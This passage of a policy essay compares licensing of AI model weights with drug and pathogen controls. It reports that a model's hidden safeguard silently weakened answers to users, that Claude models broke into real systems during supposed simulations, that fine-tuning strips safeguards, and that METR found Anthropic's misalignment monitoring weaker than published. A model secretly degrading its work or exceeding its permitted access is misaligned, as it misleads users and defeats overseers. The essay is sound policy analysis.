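The critics are right that going to court is a slow way to handle an emergency. But after June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved before the government could switch off its models, and researchers who depend on those models share some of that interest. The FRONTIER Act's combination of immediate effect, a written basis and automatic expiry seems a better compromise, though it leaves the courts out for longer than necessary.

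### The case for and against open weights

People who want to restrict open weights point out that nobody can recall them after release. Anthropic could fix the flaw in Fable's safeguards for every user at once, but if the weights had been public, the flaw would have stayed in every downloaded copy.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from a model that users run themselves. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's computers, and a user with the weights can run the model without them. Others, such as refusing requests for help with weapons, are trained into the model, and further training can undo them. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, which gave the company a chance to notice, but no company can watch what someone does with a downloaded model.

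A developer could try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, but Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearning are discouraging. An official deciding whether a company may publish a model's weights would therefore need to know what the model can do after a capable person strips its safeguards. Finding out requires fine-tuning and white-box tests, which a ban on open weights would make harder for outsiders to do.

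Supporters of openness point first to research that outsiders can do only with the weights. Open weights also help competition, because a start-up or university can adapt an existing model for a small fraction of the cost of training one. Without open weights, it would have to rent a model from one of a few companies on that company's terms.

Both sides can cite security. Criminals can run an open-weight model without supervision, but a hospital can also run one without sending patients' records to an outside company, and a software firm can use one to search for flaws in confidential code. Neither the developer nor the government can switch off any of these copies. The companies in this dispute also have money at stake. Limits on open weights would protect firms that sell access to closed models, while firms that publish weights would rather have no limits.

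The federal government weighed these arguments in a 2024 NTIA report on open weights. NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing a model's weights adds beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and advised the government to monitor the risks, decide in advance what evidence would call for action, and be ready to act.

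That recommendation was provisional, and the evidence has changed. AISI estimates that open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models at hacking. This strengthens the argument that published weights can be dangerous, but it also makes an American ban less likely to prevent the danger, because a Chinese company could publish a comparable model a few months later.

The main benefit of a ban might then be delay. A few months could be very valuable if companies used them to fix the software flaws that a new model could find, as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing were doing with Mythos. The same delay would help much less against a biological weapon, since a society can't reduce its vulnerability to disease that quickly. A ban that expired automatically would delay safety researchers' access to each new open model by a few months, while a permanent ban would deny them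 access to all future American ones.

The FRONTIER Act uses a narrower idea of marginal risk than NTIA did. It excludes the danger from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could cite a textbook or a website, but it probably couldn't cite a Chinese open-weight model that gives the same answers or argue, as Anthropic did in June, that less capable models can do the same thing. This restriction makes some sense, since developers could otherwise use each dangerous release to justify the next one. But it could also lead the Secretary to block an American model whose abilities were already available to everyone.

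### Whether weights are speech

A law that requires approval before publication also raises a constitutional question, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop people from publishing speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections even if they are not.

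The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it is published. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

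Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers write code for other people to read as well as for machines to run, but nobody writes weights, and hardly anyone can read them. The government could therefore argue that restricting weights is like restricting a machine. Interpretability researchers perhaps have the best reply, because they do read weights. A laboratory that publishes a fine-tuned model so that others can check its findings is communicating a scientific result, and a description of the model would be a poor substitute.

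If weights are speech, a licensing law would probably have to meet the conditions that the Supreme Court set in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965, when it struck down a state's system for approving films. The censor must, within a short, fixed time, either issue the licence or go to court. There, the censor has to prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. The government might avoid some of these conditions by showing that its rule didn't depend on the content of the speech. It would argue that it was judging a model's abilities rather than its expression, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the feared ability is explaining how to make a weapon.

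The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders don't fit the *Freedman* conditions well. An order takes effect before a court reviews it, and the developer has to sue to challenge it. Except on constitutional claims, courts can't review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, so a 45-day order that expired might never face ordinary review. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's draft comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because the government would have to go to court and prove its case. Safety advocates object to some of the features that would make the draft easier to defend as a restriction on speech.

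Congress could partly address each concern with a short hold on publication. A developer that wanted to publish a frontier model's weights would notify the government and wait, say, 30 days. The government would then have to allow publication or ask a court to stop it, and the court could extend the hold while it considered the case. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint that keeps things as they are until a judge can rule, and a hold works for weights only if it comes before publication. The law would also need to state that the government's silence counts as permission, and give the developer a receipt to prove it, to avoid the trouble that drug researchers have had with the HALT Fentanyl Act's 30-day notices.

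## Access that AI companies grant or refuse to outside researchers

A rule about publishing weights doesn't help researchers study a model that its developer intends to keep closed. Such a model has one supplier, as research cannabis did until 2021. The developer decides who may study the model, how closely and on what terms, and has a commercial interest in what they find.

### Project Glasswing and its successors

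Developers have limited access to new models for years. According to RUSI, OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and shared versions with partners so that people could study the effects of each version before the next came out. Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, offering it only to organisations it had selected for Project Glasswing.

Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the next rounds would prioritise infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and "safety testers". Only the safety testers seem likely to include people who study the model itself rather than use it to defend other systems.

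After the government's June order interrupted access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic gradually widened access to Mythos. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, as announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Mythos 5.1 followed in September. At first only some American organisations could use it, while Anthropic worked with the government to give others access, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

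Approved applicants can use Mythos 5.2, released in November, through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers for the cybersecurity programme.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws | Two days |
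| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems and development of attack tools | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

A university can apply as an organisation, but every applicant has to describe its security work, and Anthropic's criteria don't include alignment or interpretability research. A group that tests whether Mythos can write a working exploit probably has a good case, much stronger than that of a group that tests whether Mythos conceals its aims. The life sciences programme wouldn't help the second group either, because it is for professional research in that field.

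Fable and Mythos are the same model, so many safety researchers without access to Mythos, such as those who study flattery or deception, can usually use Fable instead. Researchers who want to measure the abilities that Fable's safeguards block need Mythos most. Interpretability researchers would gain little from it, because even the highest tier offers only black-box access with fewer refusals.

Approval can take two days for those who qualify, compared with the 95 days that the R Street Institute reports for a DEA registration. Anthropic also approves a team or a person for a type of work, whereas the DEA ties its permission to a protocol.

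But the conditions could be awkward for a university. Red Team Access requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, which would be hard for a laboratory whose students work on their own laptops. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the second application.

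### When the public model refuses safety work

Most researchers will use only Fable, so its safeguards affect more of them than the rules for Mythos do. Fable 5 launched with automated filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When a filter flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice.

Anthropic had also added a hidden safeguard to Fable, which it disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests. If a request seemed to concern the development of frontier language models, such as the infrastructure for training them, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the passage. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering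 the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Almost none of the author's friends could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable. The post gives Cammarata as an example. This is a small but clear case of a chilling effect, because they held back before Anthropic had refused them anything. They had good reason to hold back, because if Fable wrote poor code for an experiment, a researcher couldn't know whether the task was too hard or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

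The policy drew immediate criticism. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand users' probing, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives.

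Anthropic warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests. One commenter on the post reported that Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. But *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a fairly narrow target, with tasks such as building distributed training systems and designing AI chips, and doesn't list interpretability. Anthropic also says that, as of September 2026, false positives were less common for this filter than for its cybersecurity filter. There seems to be no independent count of how much safety research this filter stops.

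The other filters can catch safety research too. They check everything Fable reads, including files and search results. If a researcher asks Fable to summarise records of an AI agent's hacking attempts, the records could trigger the cybersecurity filter even if her question is harmless. Researchers who study biological risks may also have to pay for refusals, since Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology filter blocks before Fable answers.

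A measure against distillation may also hinder safety research. Since September, people with new API accounts have been unable to edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking. Anthropic made this change because distillers had used such edits to extract that thinking. A safety researcher might want to make the same edits to test whether Claude's written reasoning determines its answers.

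The safeguards also complicated independent tests of Fable 5's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. In another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards redirected to it. The combined score of 22.0% implies that Opus answered roughly 15% of the tasks.

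Switching the safeguards off would give a better measure of the underlying model, but the public can't use that version. A regulator needs scores with the safeguards off to judge what a thief with the weights could do, and scores with them on to judge what an ordinary customer could do. Without Anthropic's help, outsiders can produce only the scores with safeguards on.

### Credits and special permissions

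Some company programmes subsidise researchers' use of models rather than giving them deeper access. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic describes a discounted plan for laboratories at universities and nonprofits, and grants of up to $50,000 per project in credits for using Claude. Any researcher may apply for the credits, but the aim is to speed up scientific discovery, so a safety team would presumably have to compete with biologists and physicists. Anthropic also screens applications for biological risks, and its decisions are final.

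Such grants are generous for simple experiments. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes. An experiment that sends 10,000 questions of 2,000 tokens each and gets 1,000-token answers would therefore cost $560. Tests in which many agents work for days cost far more.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, relaxes safeguards for some biologists and security specialists. Approved users of OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* get more detailed answers on topics that could be used for good or harm, but the company still blocks help with weapons. It considers each applicant's biosafety controls, security and intended use. Researchers have to request the application form from their OpenAI account representative, which could be an obstacle for a small laboratory that doesn't have a representative.

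OpenAI has separate tiers for cybersecurity, including Trusted Access for Cyber. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access companies have given them or how much freedom they have to test a model. A tester who doesn't know which safeguards were on can't tell whether a model failed to give a dangerous answer because it lacked the ability or because a filter stopped it.

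### What METR could see, and what it could publish

A few evaluators get much more access to the models than ordinary researchers do. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which the evaluation group METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists the exceptions where a company withheld something important to the report's conclusions. In March Anthropic also showed METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

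METR's next review shows how much unpublished evidence can matter. In a risk report from August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

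Part of METR's criticism rests on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the published report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Readers of METR's review now know this, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the examples correctly.

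Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR says it made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and didn't alter its conclusions.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff much closer access. They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and would have company hardware and workspace. Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

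On November 5, METR published two results of its closer work with Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

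| METR's publication | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal risk report | To block it or remove any part | Nothing |
| Automated research review, November 5 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | To remove non-public information | METR describes every removal that mattered to its conclusions |
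| Assessment of AI's effect on research, November 5 | Extensive non-public data | To remove non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR saw more in November but could publish less of what it saw. It could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when those conclusions depended on something Anthropic had removed. This protection is valuable because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts could have helped if they had been able to see it.

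Giving outsiders access can still improve a company's own work. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

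METR's access depends on its relationship with Anthropic. A university group that wanted to test METR's conclusions would need Anthropic's agreement to see the same material. According to RUSI, evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on company employees to tell them what the company knows and which records to ask for. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information.

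The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

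Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. Either way, the dismissals could lead other employees to tell evaluators less, since that is the safest choice if they don't know what they are allowed to share.

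So far the evidence for such an effect is that three people who had just lost their jobs said they feared it. They know the company well, but they also have a grievance. Better evidence would be a drop in the number of concerns staff raise, or reports from evaluators that employees had become less forthcoming. Neither seems to be public.

### Why companies limit access

Anthropic's main public reason for restricting access is the risk of misuse. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists and has since made the filters more precise. The risk of misuse is a good reason to be careful about who can ask for help with viruses or exploits, but a poor reason to stop a trusted researcher from recording the model's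 internal activity as it completes a harmless sentence, such as one about the Eiffel Tower.

Handing over the weights is riskier, because whoever has them can remove the safeguards, and each laboratory with a copy is another place someone could steal one from. Anthropic already requires strict account security from organisations that only send questions to Mythos, so it would presumably demand much more from one that wanted the weights. Few university departments could defend a file that foreign governments want. Researchers could avoid most of this risk by running their experiments on the developer's computers, but the developer would then control the equipment and could see what they were doing.

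Trade secrets are harder to assess. Anthropic said its removals from METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company presents this as a safety concern, since competitors might build equally powerful models with weaker safeguards. But it would also want to withhold the same information for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR could see the evidence before Anthropic removed it, and a similar arrangement could work for academics who agreed to confidentiality, though they might then be unable to publish enough for anyone to repeat their work.

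Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the consumer version extends this to developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". In context, the clause may cover only models that compete with Claude, but a laboratory that wants to train a small model on Claude's answers to study how deception spreads would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

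Access also costs money. Somebody has to check applicants, and Anthropic, judging by its queue for Red Team Access, already seems to have more than it can check quickly. White-box access on the company's computers would require engineers to build and maintain the service, and would use computing power that could otherwise serve paying customers. A government or charity could cover those costs, but it couldn't make a developer offer the service.

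## Where the drug record applies to model weights and where it does not

No law requires Anthropic to turn away an interpretability researcher who asks for its model weights, so a comparison with drugs has to include what both companies and governments do. The table also includes select agents, which are closer to AI than drugs are. These are dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, that American laboratories may hold only if they register with the government.

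| Case | What the rule controls | Who grants permission | Who supplies | Time to approval | Treatment of research | What happened to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule I drugs | Making, distributing and possessing the drug | DEA, after FDA review | Registered manufacturers | 95 days on average from a complete application | Allowed with a registration, traditionally for one protocol | Active registrations rose from 693 to 842 in 2018–2023, with all the net growth in psilocybin |
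| Research cannabis, 1968–2021 | The same, plus growing | DEA, with an extra federal review until 2015 | University of Mississippi | Six years from FDA clearance to the first patient in the PTSD trial | Allowed, but only with the federal crop | Studies continued with cannabis much weaker than people were buying |
| LSD, 1963–1976 | Tests on people | FDA, plus a drug registration after 1970 | Sandoz until 1966, then NIMH | No reliable figure | Allowed with an IND | Nine programmes remained soon after Sandoz withdrew; the last study ended in 1976 |
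| Select agents | Possessing, using and transferring listed pathogens and toxins | Health or agriculture department, after a security check on each person | Other registered laboratories, or nature | 6–9 months for new staff at one Army laboratory | Allowed with a registration | More papers, but fewer per dollar |
| January 2025 export rule | Exporting the weights of the largest closed models | Commerce Department | The developer | Never tested | Open weights exempt | No effect, because the government withdrew the rule |
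| June 2026 export order | Foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | Commerce Department | Anthropic | None set; the order lasted 18 days | No separate route | Work on Fable stopped; there is no public count of projects |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Nobody in advance, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | The developer | Not applicable | Sharing a model mainly for evaluation isn't deployment | Not law |
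| Mythos 5.2 | Use of a model with fewer safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | Two days to two weeks for most applicants, as a target | Security and life sciences only | Too recent to tell |

### How strong the three complaints are

There is good evidence that licensing burdened drug researchers. GAO has described the duplicate reviews, and the DEA doesn't dispute that they happen, only whether they are necessary. There is much less evidence that the burden stopped research, since psilocybin registrations rose more than fivefold under the old rules. Requiring a licence to possess model weights would come closest to reproducing this burden, particularly if each licence covered only one project. Export law already imposes a similar burden on a laboratory that has a closed model's weights and a foreign student. The FRONTIER Act doesn't, because its yearly statement applies only to large developers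 and needs no approval.

The evidence is strongest for control of supply, because it doesn't depend on what researchers say about their own motives. Chemists measured how weak the Mississippi cannabis was, and about 70 LSD investigators lost their legal basis for using the drug when Sandoz withdrew. AI companies create the same problem without any law whenever they keep a model closed, and a ban on publishing weights would extend it to every American model it covered. The June 2026 order added another obstacle, because only Anthropic could apply for a licence. Harold Abramson faced a similar obstacle in 1965, when the FDA wanted data on LSD that in practice only Sandoz could provide.

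The chilling effect has the weakest evidence of the three, though it could be the most harmful. Nora Volkow's reluctance is one person's testimony, and Brian Barnett's survey had ten respondents. The best evidence is that some neuroscientists chose to study DOI because it didn't require a Schedule I registration.

In AI, vague rules with large penalties seem most likely to deter researchers. A university that can't tell whether the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a frontier developer, for example, may avoid fine-tuning large models. Drug researchers have had similar trouble with the HALT Fentanyl Act's 30-day notice, which has lenient terms but came without instructions. A clear rule might deter fewer people than a vague one, even if the clear rule is stricter.

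### Approval times and release dates

Delay would do more damage in AI research than in drug research, because models go out of date, while LSD is the same molecule it was in 1949. In June, R&D World (2026) cited a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

Suppose a government approved research on closed models one model at a time, and a company released a new model every 49 days. A 3-month approval, which is close to the DEA's average, would span 1.9 of the company's releases. A 14-month approval, a little longer than the year that Alex Kwan says a Schedule I approval can take, would span 8.7. At the 2023 pace of releases, the 14-month approval would have spanned 2.5.

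| Approval time | Releases by one company, at one every 49 days | Large advances, at one every 3.5 months | When approval arrives, if open models are 4–7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1–4 months before an equally capable open model |
| 14 months | 8.7 | 4 | 7–10 months after an equally capable open model |

With the quick approval, a researcher could study a closed model while no comparable open model was available. With the slow one, an equally capable open model would have been available for most of a year before she got permission, so she would want the closed model only for questions about that model in particular.

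The calculation assumes that she files a complete application on the day of release, that each approval covers one model, and that releases come at regular intervals. It also assumes that an AI regulator would be about as slow as the DEA, which nobody can know. In the June 2 executive order, the government asks developers for no more than 30 days of early access, which suggests it can work faster when it wants to.

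The 49-day figure comes from a tracker that R&D World doesn't name, but a separate count supports it. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 23 flagship releases from seven companies in the first half of 2026, or about one every 55 days per company. Large advances at the frontier are less frequent. Tunguz, an investor, put the median gap between them at about 3.5 months, and by that measure the quick approval would be shorter than the gap.

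The lag of four to seven months is AISI's estimate for hacking, and other estimates differ. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open model was level with a closed model about four months older at hacking, and with one about six months older overall. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can finish. In *How far behind are open models?*, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, 64 days after a closed model reached the same score.

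If 64 days became typical, even the 3-month approval would arrive almost a month too late. The 14-month approval would be too late under all of these estimates.

### Reasons to guard weights more tightly than drugs

Someone who steals a model's weights can make any number of identical copies, whereas someone who steals psilocybin from a laboratory gets only what was in the safe. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't reveal the theft. Production quotas make no sense for weights either, because they are a file that can be copied without limit.

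Copying also makes it riskier to share closed weights with many laboratories. Suppose 50 laboratories hold a closed model's weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them each year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, and one leak could make the model available to anyone. If the same laboratories held psilocybin and each had a 1% chance of losing its whole stock, the expected loss would be half of one laboratory's stock a year. The 1% is illustrative, but the calculation is a good reason not to send closed weights to dozens of universities. It doesn't apply to open weights, which anyone can already download.

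A leak or a mistaken release is also permanent, whereas the DEA can schedule a drug after people begin to misuse it and the police can seize what they find. The safeguards left in a published model may do very little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its test. These are strong reasons to decide before publication, but weaker reasons to take a long time deciding, because safety researchers are waiting too.

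Someone with stolen weights still needs hardware to run them, which limits the danger somewhat. But running a model can be cheap. AISI estimates that a long attempt at one of its simulated networks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's own prices. A stolen closed model would cost more to run because the thief couldn't rent it from an ordinary provider.

The most important difference is the possible scale of harm. A laboratory's stock of psilocybin can reach only a limited number of people, and most of the harm falls on those who take it. A model that helped someone make a contagious pathogen could contribute to the deaths of people who had never used it. A regulator could therefore reasonably tolerate an occasional theft of the drug but insist on preventing any theft of the model.

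It is hard to know which models are that dangerous. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success there may overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that small models couldn't yet find security flaws on their own. Possible mass harm therefore justifies strict control of the few models that tests show to be dangerous, but not copying Schedule I, which puts psilocybin in the same category as heroin.

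Research on a model can also add to the danger. A clinical trial of LSD doesn't make the drug stronger, but someone who learns how a model solves problems may learn how to train a better one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing material from METR's assessment. Some safety research helps attackers more directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, published a method for getting past a model's refusals.

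Research on model weights can produce findings that help make models more capable. Drug law offers little guidance on this risk, because Schedule I controls the substance and leaves scientists free to publish what they learn. The risk is a reason to take care with particular results, but denying outsiders the weights is a poor way to manage it. That would also stop their work on finding flaws, while developers' own staff, who are best placed to turn a finding into a more capable model, would keep their access.

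### Reasons a lighter rule could work

Researchers need psilocybin in their laboratory to study it, but they can experiment on a model remotely while it stays on the developer's computers. Fifty laboratories could therefore share one copy, which would remove most of the risk in the earlier example. For interpretability, this advantage is mostly theoretical so far, because the remote access that companies sell mostly doesn't let researchers examine a model's internals.

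Export law could weaken the advantage too. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department's export bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was outside its control, provided nobody transferred the technology or source code. The June order departed from that position. A bill pending at the time, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau explicit power over remote access. If every remote experiment by a foreign student needed a licence, keeping the weights in one place would save researchers much less trouble.

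A developer can also log everything that a remote researcher does. The DEA learns from an inventory how much psilocybin a laboratory has used, but an AI company could record each experiment. That would let it approve researchers more freely and act on misuse later. But logs help only if someone examines them well, and Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed a real break-in. The logs also let the company watch outsiders look for faults in its product, which some researchers would dislike.

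Restricting closed models hinders research less when comparable open models exist. A researcher who can't get Claude's weights can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas a cannabis researcher before 2021 had no lawful alternative to the Mississippi crop. But keeping a closed model of similar ability from a university also protects the public less, because criminals can download Kimi too.

Not every researcher can use the best substitute. On December 3, Raschka found that Kimi was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The proposed No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from using models tied to foreign adversaries, so government scientists could be left with a model almost three months further behind than the one available to colleagues at a private university.

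### Dangerous pathogens, a closer comparison

Pathogens share several of the properties that set weights apart from drugs. One vial of bacteria can grow into many, nobody can recall a virus that has spread, and misuse could kill a great many people. The law on select agents also covers some biological instructions. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, it applies to genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus.

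*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) traces the rules to two incidents. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to a white supremacist group, phoned a supplier of laboratory cultures and ordered three vials of plague bacteria. No law forbade this, but he had posed as a laboratory and eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received a listed agent. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. Investigators wanted a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, but the register included only those that had transferred it. Congress then extended the rules to possession and required a security check on everyone with access.

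In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Dias and colleagues compared the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. Morse reports the results, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
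|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the rise for *Klebsiella* leaves an increase of 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding rose sharply after 2001, and a field that suddenly gets much more money may spend it less efficiently. Morse adds that the study didn't allow for changes in the kind of research, such as more work on animals in expensive high-security laboratories. Universities were also charging more of scientists' salaries to grants, though that should have affected *Klebsiella* too. Morse helped design the original rules at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which enforces them,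 so he isn't neutral, but his objections are sound. The large gap between anthrax and Ebola, which came under the same rules, also suggests that other causes contributed.

The interviews are strong evidence that the rules had some effect. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Others had spent research money on guards and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to begin training in a less secure laboratory, although the Army had also added its own rules.

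Even so, the total number of papers rose, new scientists entered the field and more institutions took part, though many of the newcomers soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola and shrank for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in studies that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, so rules about possessing those bacteria are an unlikely cause.

There were also signs that the select agent rules discouraged research. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select agents rather than comply, and some curators reportedly destroyed their collections instead of registering them. Berger (2018) lists abandoned research as a possible indirect effect of the rules. Yet in one survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

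The programme keeps the kind of record that the DEA doesn't appear to publish. Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or accidental releases, and none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss during shipment in 3,412 transfers. This is encouraging, but no comparable count exists from before the rules. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) denied access to 18 people. However, a security check may not stop someone who already has lawful access, and the spores in the anthrax letters seem to have come from a federal laboratory.

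Morse agrees with critics that the rules do the most good for a pathogen such as smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. They do less for the many select agents that someone with microbiological training could collect outdoors. By the same logic, a licence for model weights would be most useful for a closed model with no open equivalent, and would become less useful once an open equivalent appeared.

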